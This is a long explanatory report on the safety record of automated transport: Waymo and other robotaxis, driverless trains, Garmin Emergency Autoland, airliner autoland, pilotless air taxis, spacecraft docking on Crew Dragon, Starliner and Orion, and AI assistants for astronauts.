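Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human-driven car, which is old and whose driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. Infobae reported that they think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. They are partly right, but emergency braking mostly prevents a car from hitting the one ahead, and Waymo's largest gains are at intersections. Waymo also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. Comparing them with sober, attentive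 drivers is harder because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody aboard, so there were fewer people to hurt. This makes the injury figures look somewhat better than they otherwise would. The airbag figures show a similar improvement, and empty cars don't affect them because the airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

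Waymo also chooses which results to display. Waymo (2025) says it removed police-reported crashes from its public page in September 2025 because California police under-record minor crashes, which makes the comparison unreliable. The numbers can still be downloaded. However, the cars had looked least impressive on this measure. In Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, police-reported crashes were 55% fewer and injury crashes 80% fewer.

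### Deaths are still too rare to judge

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the same four cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would include only about six. The institute found no fatal crash in the federal reports on automated cars for 2021 to 2024.

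Federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car struck the rider and drove off. Waymo has begun publishing figures for fatal crashes by human drivers, broken down by place and hour, so that its own record can be compared with theirs once its cars have driven enough miles.

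### What remote staff do

When the software in a driverless Waymo car cannot determine what is happening on the road, such as whether a row of cones closes the lane, it sends a request to a human remote assistant. The assistant sees live video from the car's cameras and a diagram of what the sensors have detected. The request is often a multiple-choice question, such as "is the road ahead closed?" The assistant picks an answer or proposes a path around the obstacle. The software checks this advice against the sensor data before using or rejecting it, and controls the steering and braking throughout. If the car still cannot proceed, Waymo can send someone to move it.

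Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. That is about 40 cars per assistant, too many for one person to watch at once, so the assistants help on request rather than supervise continuously, though this is still a kind of supervision. The low crash rate reflects the work of both the cars and the staff, and the published data cannot show what it would be without the staff. The federal reports do not help because, as Teoh and colleagues complain, they do not separate remote driving from remote assistance.

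### School buses, a power cut and a dragged pedestrian

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin counted 19 times a Waymo had passed a stopped bus, some of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update, because a car might stop for a bus and then set off again while the bus's signals were still on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation in January 2026.

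None of the Austin incidents would count toward a crash rate, because the cars hit nobody. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still break a rule that protects children, and any resulting injuries may take a long time to appear in the statistics. The NTSB is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's remote assistants could not answer requests from its driverless cars quickly enough. A fire at an electrical substation had left about 130,000 customers without power and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, and Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that a light was out.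 Staff normally answer these scattered requests quickly, but so many arrived at once that evening that the queue grew, and cars waiting in intersections blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service and later changed the software to rely less on confirmation.

Here too, failures are not always independent. A staff of 70 may be ample if cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, but far too small if a whole city loses power. Roadworks caused a milder problem in May 2026, when Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled them.

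The most serious failure involved a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car braked hard but struck her and stopped. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected that she was underneath. The car then followed its post-crash rules and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

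Pulling over is normally the right fallback, and the system did so competently. But it had misinterpreted the situation, and pulling over caused a second injury. A human driver who had just felt that impact would probably have got out to look.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly on the ground that the company had misrepresented what happened. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that left out the dragging, and in a separate settlement with federal prosecutors it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

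### Tesla and the Chinese services

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides there with no employee aboard. Its cars rely on cameras and lack the laser sensors that Waymo uses, so Waymo's record is of little use in predicting how they will perform. Tesla must file federal crash reports, but in its reports for 2025 it withheld descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information.

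The larger gap is mileage. Companies must report their crashes but not how far they drive, or whether a person was in the driver's seat, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so no one can calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. This can reveal an unusual share of collisions at intersections, for instance, but a company with an ordinary mix could still crash twice as often as any other.

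China's biggest driverless taxi service is Baidu's Apollo Go. In November 2025 Baidu reported 17 million rides in total and about 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) with nobody in the driver's seat. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities. These large operations show that Waymo is not the only company that can run such a service. There appears to be no Chinese equivalent of the public US crash reports, so outsiders cannot yet judge how safe the Chinese services are by comparing injuries with distance driven.

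### Trains without staff

Trains have run without staff aboard for much longer. Lille, in France, opened a driverless metro line in 1983, and by 2018 the public transport association UITP counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities. Railway engineers grade automation from 0 to 4. At grade 4 a train starts, stops, works its doors and responds to faults with no employee on board, while staff in a control centre watch the line and speak to passengers.

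The software that runs driverless trains is conventional automation. Each train continually reports its position, and the signalling system sends back the furthest point it may safely reach, such as a short distance behind the train in front. The onboard computer works out how fast the train can go and still stop in time. A train travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 20² ÷ (2 × 1) = 200 metres to stop. If the limit is 500 metres ahead, the train can travel another 300 metres before it must brake. The train also stops if the radio link fails.

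A metro can use such a simple rule because its builders have removed most of what makes driving hard. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep out cars and pedestrians, and many stations have platform doors that open only when a train is in place. The train does not have to steer, recognise cyclists or predict whether a child will run in front of it, because cyclists and children should not be on the track. It can also nearly always reach a safe state by stopping, whereas a car in a fast lane cannot and an aircraft in flight never can.

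The accidents that do happen tend to come from equipment faults or human error. In Yokohama in June 2019, an unattended train set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen passengers. The control system had registered the train's change of direction, but a broken wire kept the signal from reaching the motors, which stayed in their old setting. Near Kuala Lumpur's Petronas Towers in May 2021, an automatic train with 213 passengers collided head-on with an empty train that a driver was operating by hand. More than 200 people were hurt. Investigators found that the driver had set off in the wrong direction. The automatic train could run safely only if the metro kept the line clear of anything unexpected.

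Unattended trains are good evidence that people will board a vehicle with no operator and can use it safely. But they are weak evidence about robotaxis, because much of the trains' safety comes from fencing off the track.

### Ships

Autonomous shipping is at an earlier stage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for ships that software or people ashore can operate. It plans a voluntary version in 2026 and a mandatory one in force from January 2032. Most vessels that companies describe as autonomous still carry a crew. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, designed to sail with nobody aboard, entered commercial service in 2022 with people on the bridge. Also in 2022, the *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a small research vessel, crossed the Atlantic with nobody aboard, though mechanical trouble forced it to divert to the Azores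 and then to Canada. An uncrewed ship in open water has far more time to react than a car, but no one aboard to repair the engine if it fails far from port.

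## Aircraft that land or fly themselves in service

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades with two pilots watching. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a conventional automation system first certified in 2020, lands a small aircraft when nobody aboard can fly it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, a crash in October 1999 inspired the system. The pilots of a Learjet that had lost cabin pressure stopped answering controllers, and nearly four hours later the jet spun into the ground in South Dakota, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and the five others aboard.

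### How Garmin Autoland works

A pilot or passenger can start the system by pressing a guarded button. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots and controllers, lists three conditions that can also start it automatically: loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight that the autopilot has had to level out for some time, and a long period without pilot input.

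When the cabin loses pressure, a separate function, Emergency Descent Mode, acts first. By default it turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left, away from its route, and descends to 15,000 feet, where the air is thicker and a pilot who has passed out may recover. If nobody has switched the descent mode off by then, Autoland takes over. A delay of up to 10 seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic start, lets people aboard cancel a false alarm. A pilot can also take back control at any time after that by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

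Autoland then sets the aircraft's transponder, which identifies it on radar, to the emergency code 7700. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that this delay gives controllers time to move other aircraft out of the way.

The system looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles (370 km), or within range of the remaining fuel if that is less. The airport must have a published approach that an aircraft can fly by satellite navigation. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for EASA, lists the main factors in the choice as runway length and width, distance, fuel, terrain and weather. The system also takes wind into account and favors airports with a control tower. It is unlikely to choose a government airfield, an airport with an unusually steep approach, or one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. It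 receives weather reports by data link and picks another airport if rain at the chosen one exceeds a set limit.

The planned route clears terrain by at least 1,000 feet. If the aircraft arrives too high, it descends in a holding pattern before starting the approach. Satellite navigation keeps it in line with the runway, and a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground, helps time the flare, when the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown. Garmin had first tried to use GPS alone for the last part of the landing, but Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland* reports that the results varied with signal quality. After touchdown the system steers along the centreline, brakes to a stop and leaves the aircraft on the runway. On most types it also shuts down the engines.

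Franklin warns that the system may fail if the aircraft has a mechanical fault or runs out of fuel, or if something blocks the controls, such as a passenger's feet on the rudder pedals. If the GPS signal disappears, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

### It announces its plans but takes no instructions

Autoland transmits synthesised voice messages on the last frequency the pilot used and on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency. The first is a Mayday call with the aircraft's registration. The next includes the words "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's distance and direction from the chosen airport, the runway and the minutes to landing. Near the airport, Autoland repeats the message on the local frequency every 90 seconds. After landing, it warns that a disabled aircraft is on the runway.

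Controllers cannot change what the aircraft does by replying to it. Garmin's system does not interpret speech, so everyone else has to adapt to the aircraft. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, warned them that their calls might go unanswered. A passenger can talk to controllers by following prompts on a touchscreen, but cannot give the system a new heading.

The system cannot detect other aircraft and may land against the flow of traffic. It will not break off the landing and try again (a go-around) if a lorry is on the runway. Early versions did not check for closed runways, though the Civil Aviation Authority says newer software avoids airports clearly listed as closed.

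Sources disagree about whether an aircraft under Autoland can follow instructions from TCAS, a device on many aircraft that helps prevent mid-air collisions by telling one pilot to climb and the other to descend. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper for the international controllers' federation, claims that it can. The British and American regulators both say that it cannot, which is the safer assumption for anyone flying nearby.

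IFATCA advises against giving such an aircraft instructions and expecting it to follow them. It also notes that many controllers are not required, or even able, to listen to the emergency frequency, and that no international standard covers how these systems should behave.

### The King Air landing of 20 December 2025

The first real emergency landing by Autoland took place near Denver, with two conscious pilots aboard a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984. A workshop had fitted the system in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The plane's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, was moving it from Aspen without passengers.

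AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the fullest account, based on the operator's statement and a recording of the tower's radio traffic. The aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport.

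It is not entirely clear why Autoland took over from pilots who were awake. According to the FAA's overview, the system activates only if no one responds to a check after the emergency descent. The Civil Aviation Authority says it activates unless someone switches off the descent mode, which fits this flight better. The pilots could have cancelled Autoland, but the operator says they chose to leave it on because they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft and no explanation for the pressure loss. They could not keep some of its functions and take over others. They monitored it and were ready to fly by hand.

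Meanwhile, the synthesised voice reported pilot incapacitation over the radio. In one broadcast it announced that the aircraft was two miles south of the airport and would land in 19 minutes. The aircraft then flew a wide circle before lining up with the runway. Another pilot in the area heard a crew member, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say that they had lost cabin pressure. But the crew could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland, and the tower treated the aircraft as having no radio. A controller cleared it to land on any runway, in case anyone could hear, and held other traffic while the airport closed. The King Air landed on runway 30R and no one was hurt. The next day it flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough to breathe normally without a pressurised cabin.

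The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator relied on a rule that lets a captain break any other rule to the extent an emergency requires. Some pilots praised the crew's decision not to take over, and others condemned it. Its defenders can argue that the aircraft was already flying a workable plan and that taking over would have added work at a bad moment. One objection is that the pilots were supervising a system whose manual told them little about its limits. The Air Current found that the manual did not mention, for example, that the system cannot abandon a landing and go around.

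The FAA said it was investigating. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the NTSB was gathering information to decide whether the event qualified for an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published a finding since.

### How much one landing proves

Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reported that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models carried the system by October 2026. Nearly 250 of them had received it after delivery. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded real-world activation, which was on the King Air.

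With one success in one attempt, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is only 5%. The size of the fleet does not raise this bound, because an aircraft that never activates the system provides no evidence of how well the system lands.

The landing was also supervised, and conditions at the airport were easy. The tower reported a wind of 6 knots, about 50 degrees off the runway's direction, giving a crosswind of less than 5 knots. There is still no recorded case of Autoland saving an aircraft whose pilot could not fly. However, the flight combined a real pressure failure with icing and mountains, in conditions that no test team had chosen.

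Most of the evidence that the system can land therefore comes from testing. Garmin began flight tests in 2014 and made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016. Its engineers added imaginary runways, 5,000 feet above the plains of Kansas, to the airport database and "landed" on them hundreds of times to practise the flare in different crosswinds with room to recover. Later tests covered the whole sequence. A Garmin employee described one to Avionics News (2021) in which a Piper climbed, someone pushed the button, and the system flew to Garden City and landed while broadcasting its messages. Each new aircraft model also needs approval. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Pilatus completed certification flights from activation to engine shutdown before its PC-12 PRO won approval in September 2026.

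If 1,000 comparable test landings all succeeded, the lower bound on the success rate would rise from 5% to 99.7% by the rule of three. Regulators would then have good evidence about how a fully working aircraft lands in the conditions tested, but less about landings with a damaged aircraft, an out-of-date terrain database or a passenger leaning on the controls.

The fleet's ordinary flights are more useful for judging another risk, that the system will take over when nobody needs it. This has happened at least once, in September 2024, when something struck the windshield of a Cirrus jet approaching Austin. The emergency landing system activated without a command, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024). AVweb's *Mystery In-Flight Strike Leads To Autoland Activation* reported that the system activated twice, and IFATCA says each activation lasted 10 seconds.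 The pilot landed safely. The same fault could be more dangerous if the pilot did not know how to cancel the activation, or if it happened close to the ground with other aircraft nearby.

### A lower bar for emergencies

Regulators let Garmin's automatic landing system meet a lower standard of reliability than they set for automatic landing on airliners. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation business, told The Air Current that the system is for a "post-catastrophic" event, when the only pilot is unconscious and the people aboard will probably die unless something else lands the aircraft.

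Suppose an aircraft is left with nobody able to fly it once per million flight hours, and Autoland fails in one of every 100 such emergencies. Autoland would then reduce crashes from this cause from one per million flight hours to one per 100 million. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in a system used for routine landings, because one landing in every 100 would end in a crash.

Straub said that insisting on the one-in-a-billion airliner target would have put the system out of reach of much of the light-aircraft market. He declined to say which requirements the regulators had relaxed or what level of assurance applied to the software. The FAA gave no details either, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the airliner standard the system is.

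The safety case for Autoland compares it with an aircraft that nobody is flying, but on the King Air the alternative was two trained pilots with oxygen. If such a crew would lose the aircraft in one emergency out of 1,000, an unsupervised system that failed one time in 100 would be ten times as dangerous. The crew's supervision should reduce that risk, but how much depends on whether they would notice a fault in time, and Garmin had not designed the system around pilots supervising it. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aircraft certification, told The Air Current that automating every task in a function is generally safer because it removes errors in the exchange between pilot and machine. Those errors were possible again on the December flight, since both pilots were awake and legally responsible for what the aircraft did. Garmin says it is learning from the event.

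Companies that want to automate everyday flights cannot justify their systems as emergency measures. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for Cessna Caravans, says it is designing the system to meet the normal standards for small aircraft and the existing standards for automatic landing.

### Automatic landing on airliners

An airliner landing in thick fog usually follows two radio beams from equipment near the runway. One marks the centreline and the other the angle of descent, typically 3 degrees. The autopilot measures how far the aircraft has strayed from each beam and corrects its path, then uses a radio altimeter to time the flare. At suitably equipped airports, the crew can land this way when they can see less than 100 metres along the runway.

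The Air Current notes that the standards for these landings require double or triple redundancy in the autopilots, altimeters and navigation equipment. If an aircraft has only two independent channels and they disagree, there is no way to tell from the disagreement which one is wrong, so the safest response is usually for the crew to go around. A third channel allows the system to ignore the one that disagrees with the other two and continue the landing. The crew check before the approach that enough of this equipment is working, and watch for warnings all the way down.

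Automatic landing also depends on precautions at the airport. In fog, controllers keep vehicles and other aircraft away from the antennas, because a large metal object can bend the beams. In November 2011, the crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 chose to land automatically at Munich when the weather was good enough that controllers were not taking the full precautions. An airliner taking off ahead disturbed the centreline beam. The 777 followed the beam off the side of the runway, but nobody was hurt.

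| | Airliner landing in fog | Garmin Emergency Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Normal flights, within set limits | Emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation |
| Guidance | Radio beams from the airport, plus radio altimeters | Satellite navigation, plus a radio altimeter |
| Reliability standard | Double or triple redundancy | Lower, with details undisclosed |
| Supervision | Two pilots, who can take over | None required |
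| If the runway is blocked | The crew can go around | The system lands anyway |

Manufacturers test airliners' automatic landing systems across a wide range of weights, winds, altitudes and runway slopes. Airbus (2023) says its crews fly a very large number of approaches, then complete the assessment in a simulator that flight tests have validated. Airbus certifies the system for landing with all engines working and with one engine out. Testing in strong wind depends on the weather. Boeing's *Extreme winds put 737-10 to the test* (2026) describes how teams spent months planning and looking for suitable gusty crosswinds before flying in Midland, Texas.

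Airliners have some automatic protection against an unresponsive crew, but a person still has to land the aircraft. If an Airbus A350 loses cabin pressure and its pilots do not react to the alert within 15 seconds, the autopilot starts a rapid descent to a height where people can breathe.

Airbus coordinates a European research project called SOLO, which is studying how an airliner could reach a runway if its crew were incapacitated. Simulations in late 2025 examined how early an airport should stop other landings. The German air traffic service tried stopping them when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, while a Spanish research centre suggested 50. At an average of 180 knots, that would close the runway for about 8 or 17 minutes before touchdown. IFATCA, which advises the project, thought the simulations were unrealistically "perfect" and expected real workloads to be higher. The project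 has not settled who would be responsible for keeping other aircraft clear.

### Passenger aircraft with no pilot's seat

Chinese regulators have approved a passenger aircraft that flies with no pilot aboard, EHang's EH216-S. It is a two-seat electric aircraft with 16 propellers and no flight controls for its passengers. It follows a route that staff load before the flight. Supervisors in a ground control centre monitor the flight over a mobile data network and can intervene.

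The Civil Aviation Administration of China approved the design in October 2023, under special conditions. In March 2025 it issued the first operating certificates for carrying paying passengers, to an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou and a joint venture in Hefei. The design approval covers the aircraft, while an operating certificate also covers the company's staff, maintenance and procedures. The operators were initially approved for sightseeing and began with trial flights. Short trips along fixed routes from prepared sites avoid much of what makes a pilot's job hard, such as choosing a new destination or negotiating a path through busy airspace.

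They do not remove the consequences of a failure in the air. An aircraft with small fixed propellers cannot glide like an aeroplane or use its rotor to slow an unpowered descent like a helicopter, so it needs enough working motors and battery power to reach the ground under control.

EHang said that its certification work included more than 40,000 test flights. If 40,000 flights had all ended safely, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 13,000 flights. If the flights averaged ten minutes, that limit would be about one failure in 2,200 hours, which is far from directly proving that the aircraft is as reliable as an airliner. A clean record on sightseeing routes would also be weak evidence that a taxi service across a city would be safe, because the weather could change along the way and the landing site might be occupied.

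In the United States, Boeing's subsidiary Wisk is developing a larger pilotless air taxi with four passenger seats. Wisk plans to have supervisors on the ground oversee the flights. The current design, Generation 6, first flew in December 2025 in California with nobody aboard. Wisk was then still seeking the FAA certification it would need to carry paying passengers.

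## Automatic control and AI assistants in spaceflight

Conventional automation does most of the flying on crewed spacecraft. The Soviet Union docked two uncrewed spacecraft automatically in 1967, and SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule now carries astronauts to the International Space Station without anyone steering it. Rule-based software works well in spaceflight because engineers can calculate orbits very accurately and there is almost no other traffic.

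The AI assistants that astronauts have tried in space are separate from the flight software and mostly answer questions or look up documents. There appears to be no public record of a language model controlling a crewed spacecraft, although one has adjusted the settings of a computer on the outside of the space station.

### How Crew Dragon docks

A spacecraft in a low orbit moves faster than one in a higher orbit, so Crew Dragon starts below the station and catches up. In NASA's outline of a Dragon flight, the capsule raises its orbit with a series of engine burns, sets up a radio link with the station and begins relative navigation, measuring its position and speed relative to the station instead of the Earth. At long range, it can compare satellite-navigation readings from the two craft. At closer range, it uses cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflections of laser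 light.

The flight computer compares these measurements with a planned path and fires small thrusters to correct the difference. An aircraft autopilot holds a selected altitude in much the same way, but Dragon's computer has to control movement in three directions and rotation about three axes, known together as six degrees of freedom.

Two imaginary boundaries surround the station. The outer one, the approach ellipsoid, is 4 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide and deep, according to NASA's *Crew Dragon Exits Station’s Approach Ellipsoid* (2020). The inner one, the keep-out sphere, is a 200-metre safety zone. Dragon needs permission to cross each boundary. The table shows the main steps, based on Space Explored's timeline for the Crew-3 flight and accounts of Dragon's first docking by Davis (2019) and Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX crew capsule welcomed aboard space station*.

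| Position | What Dragon does | What it needs before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 km away | Follows a path outside the ellipsoid | A "go" from flight controllers for the burn that takes it inside |
| 400 m directly below the station | Prepares to swing up in front of the station | A "go" to enter the keep-out sphere |
| 20 m from the station | Holds its position | A final "go" from SpaceX and NASA |
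| At the docking port | Latches lightly, then locks on with hooks up to 15 minutes later | Nothing further |

In its commentary on a cargo Dragon's arrival, NASA explained that the capsule's path before it entered the ellipsoid would keep it outside for at least 24 hours even if nobody did anything. In the last stretch, the spacecraft must stay inside a narrow corridor leading to the port, and it backs away if it strays too far. Astronauts on the station can also order it to leave. Spaceflight Now reported that they tested this on Dragon's first visit by sending a retreat command, and that the capsule briefly paused its approach.

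The software does all the steering, but people decide at each stage whether the docking should continue. They have plenty of time to decide, because a capsule closing at 10 centimetres a second takes more than three minutes to cover the last 20 metres, and it can wait there if something looks wrong. In March 2023, Crew-6 waited near the station for about an hour because of a faulty sensor on a docking hook, while engineers on the ground prepared a software workaround.

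Crew Dragon first docked with the International Space Station on 3 March 2019 with nobody aboard, becoming the first American spacecraft to dock there autonomously (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *SpaceX's Crew Dragon becomes first American spacecraft to dock autonomously*, 2019). On its first flight with astronauts, in May 2020, Doug Hurley and Bob Behnken used a touchscreen to steer the capsule when it was about 220 metres from the station, to test whether a crew could dock by hand if the automatic system failed.

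Dragon's tenth regular crew rotation launched in March 2025 (Buntz, 2025, *SpaceX's autonomous docking technology could enable stranded astronauts' return*), and the twelfth followed in February 2026. Including test flights, private crews and cargo missions, this generation of Dragon has docked more than 30 times without a collision. By the rule of three, that record alone shows only that the failure rate is below about 10% per docking. The hold points and retreat commands are better grounds for confidence because they let a docking attempt fail without causing an accident, but they only help if the spacecraft can still manoeuvre.

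### Starliner loses its thrusters

Boeing's Starliner capsule, which NASA ordered as an alternative to Crew Dragon, also docks automatically. Its first crewed launch, on 5 June 2024, carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Thrusters had failed on its earlier uncrewed flights, and before launch Wilmore told Boeing's chief engineer that the thrusters and valves worried him most. He described the approach to the station in an interview with Berger, in *Starliner’s flight to the space station was far wilder*.

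Starliner has 28 small manoeuvring thrusters on its service module. Two of them failed during the approach, and Wilmore took manual control about 260 metres from the station. Another failure could have put full control of the spacecraft at risk, so the flight rules required the crew to move away from the station. Flight directors in Houston were already discussing whether to waive the rule, but Wilmore did not know this.

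Then a third thruster failed, and a fourth, and Starliner could no longer move forward. Wilmore could still turn it, but the controls were sluggish compared with the day before. The capsule was also slightly below the station, where its orbit would tend to carry it away. Williams was worried about the automation too. Starliner navigated by keeping its cameras on the station, and the software would abort the approach by itself if the capsule's nose drifted too far off target.

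Returning to Earth was not clearly safer, because Starliner needed the same thrusters to position itself for the burn that would bring it out of orbit. Controllers decided to reset the failed thrusters, which meant Wilmore had to let go of the controls. He waited until the capsule seemed stable and called "Hands off." The controllers overrode the flight computer and fired the thrusters it had shut down. Two of them started working again, but a fifth then failed. After a second reset, all but one were working. Wilmore feared he might not be able to regain control, but he handed it back to the computer, and Starliner docked automatically.

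NASA published its investigation report in February 2026. According to SpaceQ (2026), the investigation found that five thrusters had triggered the software that detects faults and shuts down suspect equipment. The probable causes were oxidiser partly vaporising, deformed Teflon parts restricting the flow through valves, and the large number of firings commanded by the guidance software. According to the report, Wilmore's manual flying had not specifically contributed.

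The investigators supported the decision to dock. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, they thought that backing away to try again, or returning to Earth immediately, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew in greater danger. A computer that strictly followed the original flight rule would have backed away. Wilmore flew manually to keep the capsule near the station while Mission Control got the thrusters working, and the automatic system then completed the docking. Nobody can know whether the computer could have held position as well as he did with four thrusters out.

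Starliner flew home without a crew in September 2024 and landed safely under automatic control. During the descent, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving only one backup for that direction of control. The investigators concluded that losing the backup too would have killed any crew aboard. They blamed the mission's problems on weak oversight by NASA, inadequate engineering at Boeing and a NASA culture that accepted too much risk in order to keep two providers. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of manoeuvrability and the cost of the damage.

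### What the Artemis II crew flew by hand

In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's Orion capsule. Before launch, NASA said that many of Orion's manoeuvres, such as the big engine burns, were automated. The commander, Reid Wiseman, told NASA that the spacecraft would fly autonomously most of the time, but that a crew member could take the controls if something went wrong.

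The main test of manual flying came about three hours into the mission and lasted roughly 70 minutes. The crew used the rocket's discarded upper stage as a stand-in for another spacecraft. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) describes how Orion turned around automatically to face the stage and stopped about 300 feet away. The pilot, Victor Glover, then steered to within about 30 feet, backed off and repeated the exercise with a target on the stage's side. He found that the capsule responded quickly in pitch and yaw but rolled very slowly. Orion then backed away with an automated burn, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*.

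Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen later took turns flying Orion in deep space for 41 minutes, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*. They tried two thruster modes, one controlling six degrees of freedom and the other three. NASA cancelled a further session on day 8 (NASA, 2026). Dicht's *Artemis II Mission Day 8 Recap April 8* attributes the cancellation to a pressurisation problem in the service module that controllers wanted to investigate.

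These two sessions total 111 minutes, less than 1% of a flight of about ten days. That makes Orion look more automated than it is, because a spacecraft coasting to the Moon needs very little steering. Manual flying also relies on software. When an astronaut moves a hand controller, Orion's flight computer works out which of 24 thrusters to fire and when.

Artemis II tested how Orion handles, so it provides little evidence of how well the crew would have coped with a failure. The next mission, planned for 2027, should provide stronger evidence because Orion is due to dock with at least one lunar lander in Earth orbit.

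### Assistants for astronauts

NASA and other organisations have tested AI systems as crew assistants, which is a separate line of work from automatic docking. None of the five in the table controlled a spacecraft's flight.

| Assistant | What it was for | What it could command | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMON, space station, from 2018 | Conversation, displaying procedures, taking pictures | Its own fans and camera | Demonstrations |
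| Callisto, Artemis I, 2022 | Spoken questions about the flight, video calls | Cabin lights | Demonstrations |
| Space Llama, space station, 2025 | Finding technical information, help with maintenance | No spacecraft systems known | No performance figures found |
| Wukong AI, China's Tiangong station, 2025 | Answering the crew's questions, support for spacewalks | No spacecraft systems known | No performance figures found |
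| NASA and Google's medical assistant, on the ground, 2025 | Suggesting diagnoses and treatment | Nothing | Doctors' ratings in three practice cases |

CIMON was a floating, ball-shaped robot that Airbus built for the German space agency. It used IBM's Watson software, running on computers on Earth, to interpret speech. In its first session with the astronaut Alexander Gerst, in November 2018, it found his face, guided him through a procedure and played his favourite song. It then had trouble moving on from the music when he asked. This was harmless in a companion robot but would be a serious fault in a system that controlled thrusters.

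The Callisto test put Amazon's Alexa voice assistant aboard Orion on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. People in Houston took the astronauts' place and spoke to it over the link to the spacecraft. Alexa could report flight data and turn lights on and off when asked, but it had no part in flying Orion. The test showed that a voice assistant could work on a spacecraft far from Earth without the usual internet connection, but not how well it would understand a frightened crew in a noisy cabin.

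Space Llama is a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 language model that Meta and the contractor Booz Allen put on the International Space Station. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes it as a tool for astronauts, for example in place of paper manuals, and not as an autonomous controller. China's Wukong AI has a similar role. The crew of the Tiangong station consulted it while preparing for a spacewalk in August 2025. These assistants cannot operate equipment themselves, but a wrong answer could still cause harm if an astronaut followed it, so their error rates matter, and none have been published.

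On a long mission, the crew may have no doctor aboard and no quick way to consult one. NASA and Google tested an AI medical assistant for this situation by asking three doctors, one of them an astronaut, to judge how it handled three practice cases. The doctors rated its assessment and plan as 88% likely to be correct for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for pain in the side. These figures are expert opinions about three invented patients, so they are better read as an early check than as an accuracy rate.

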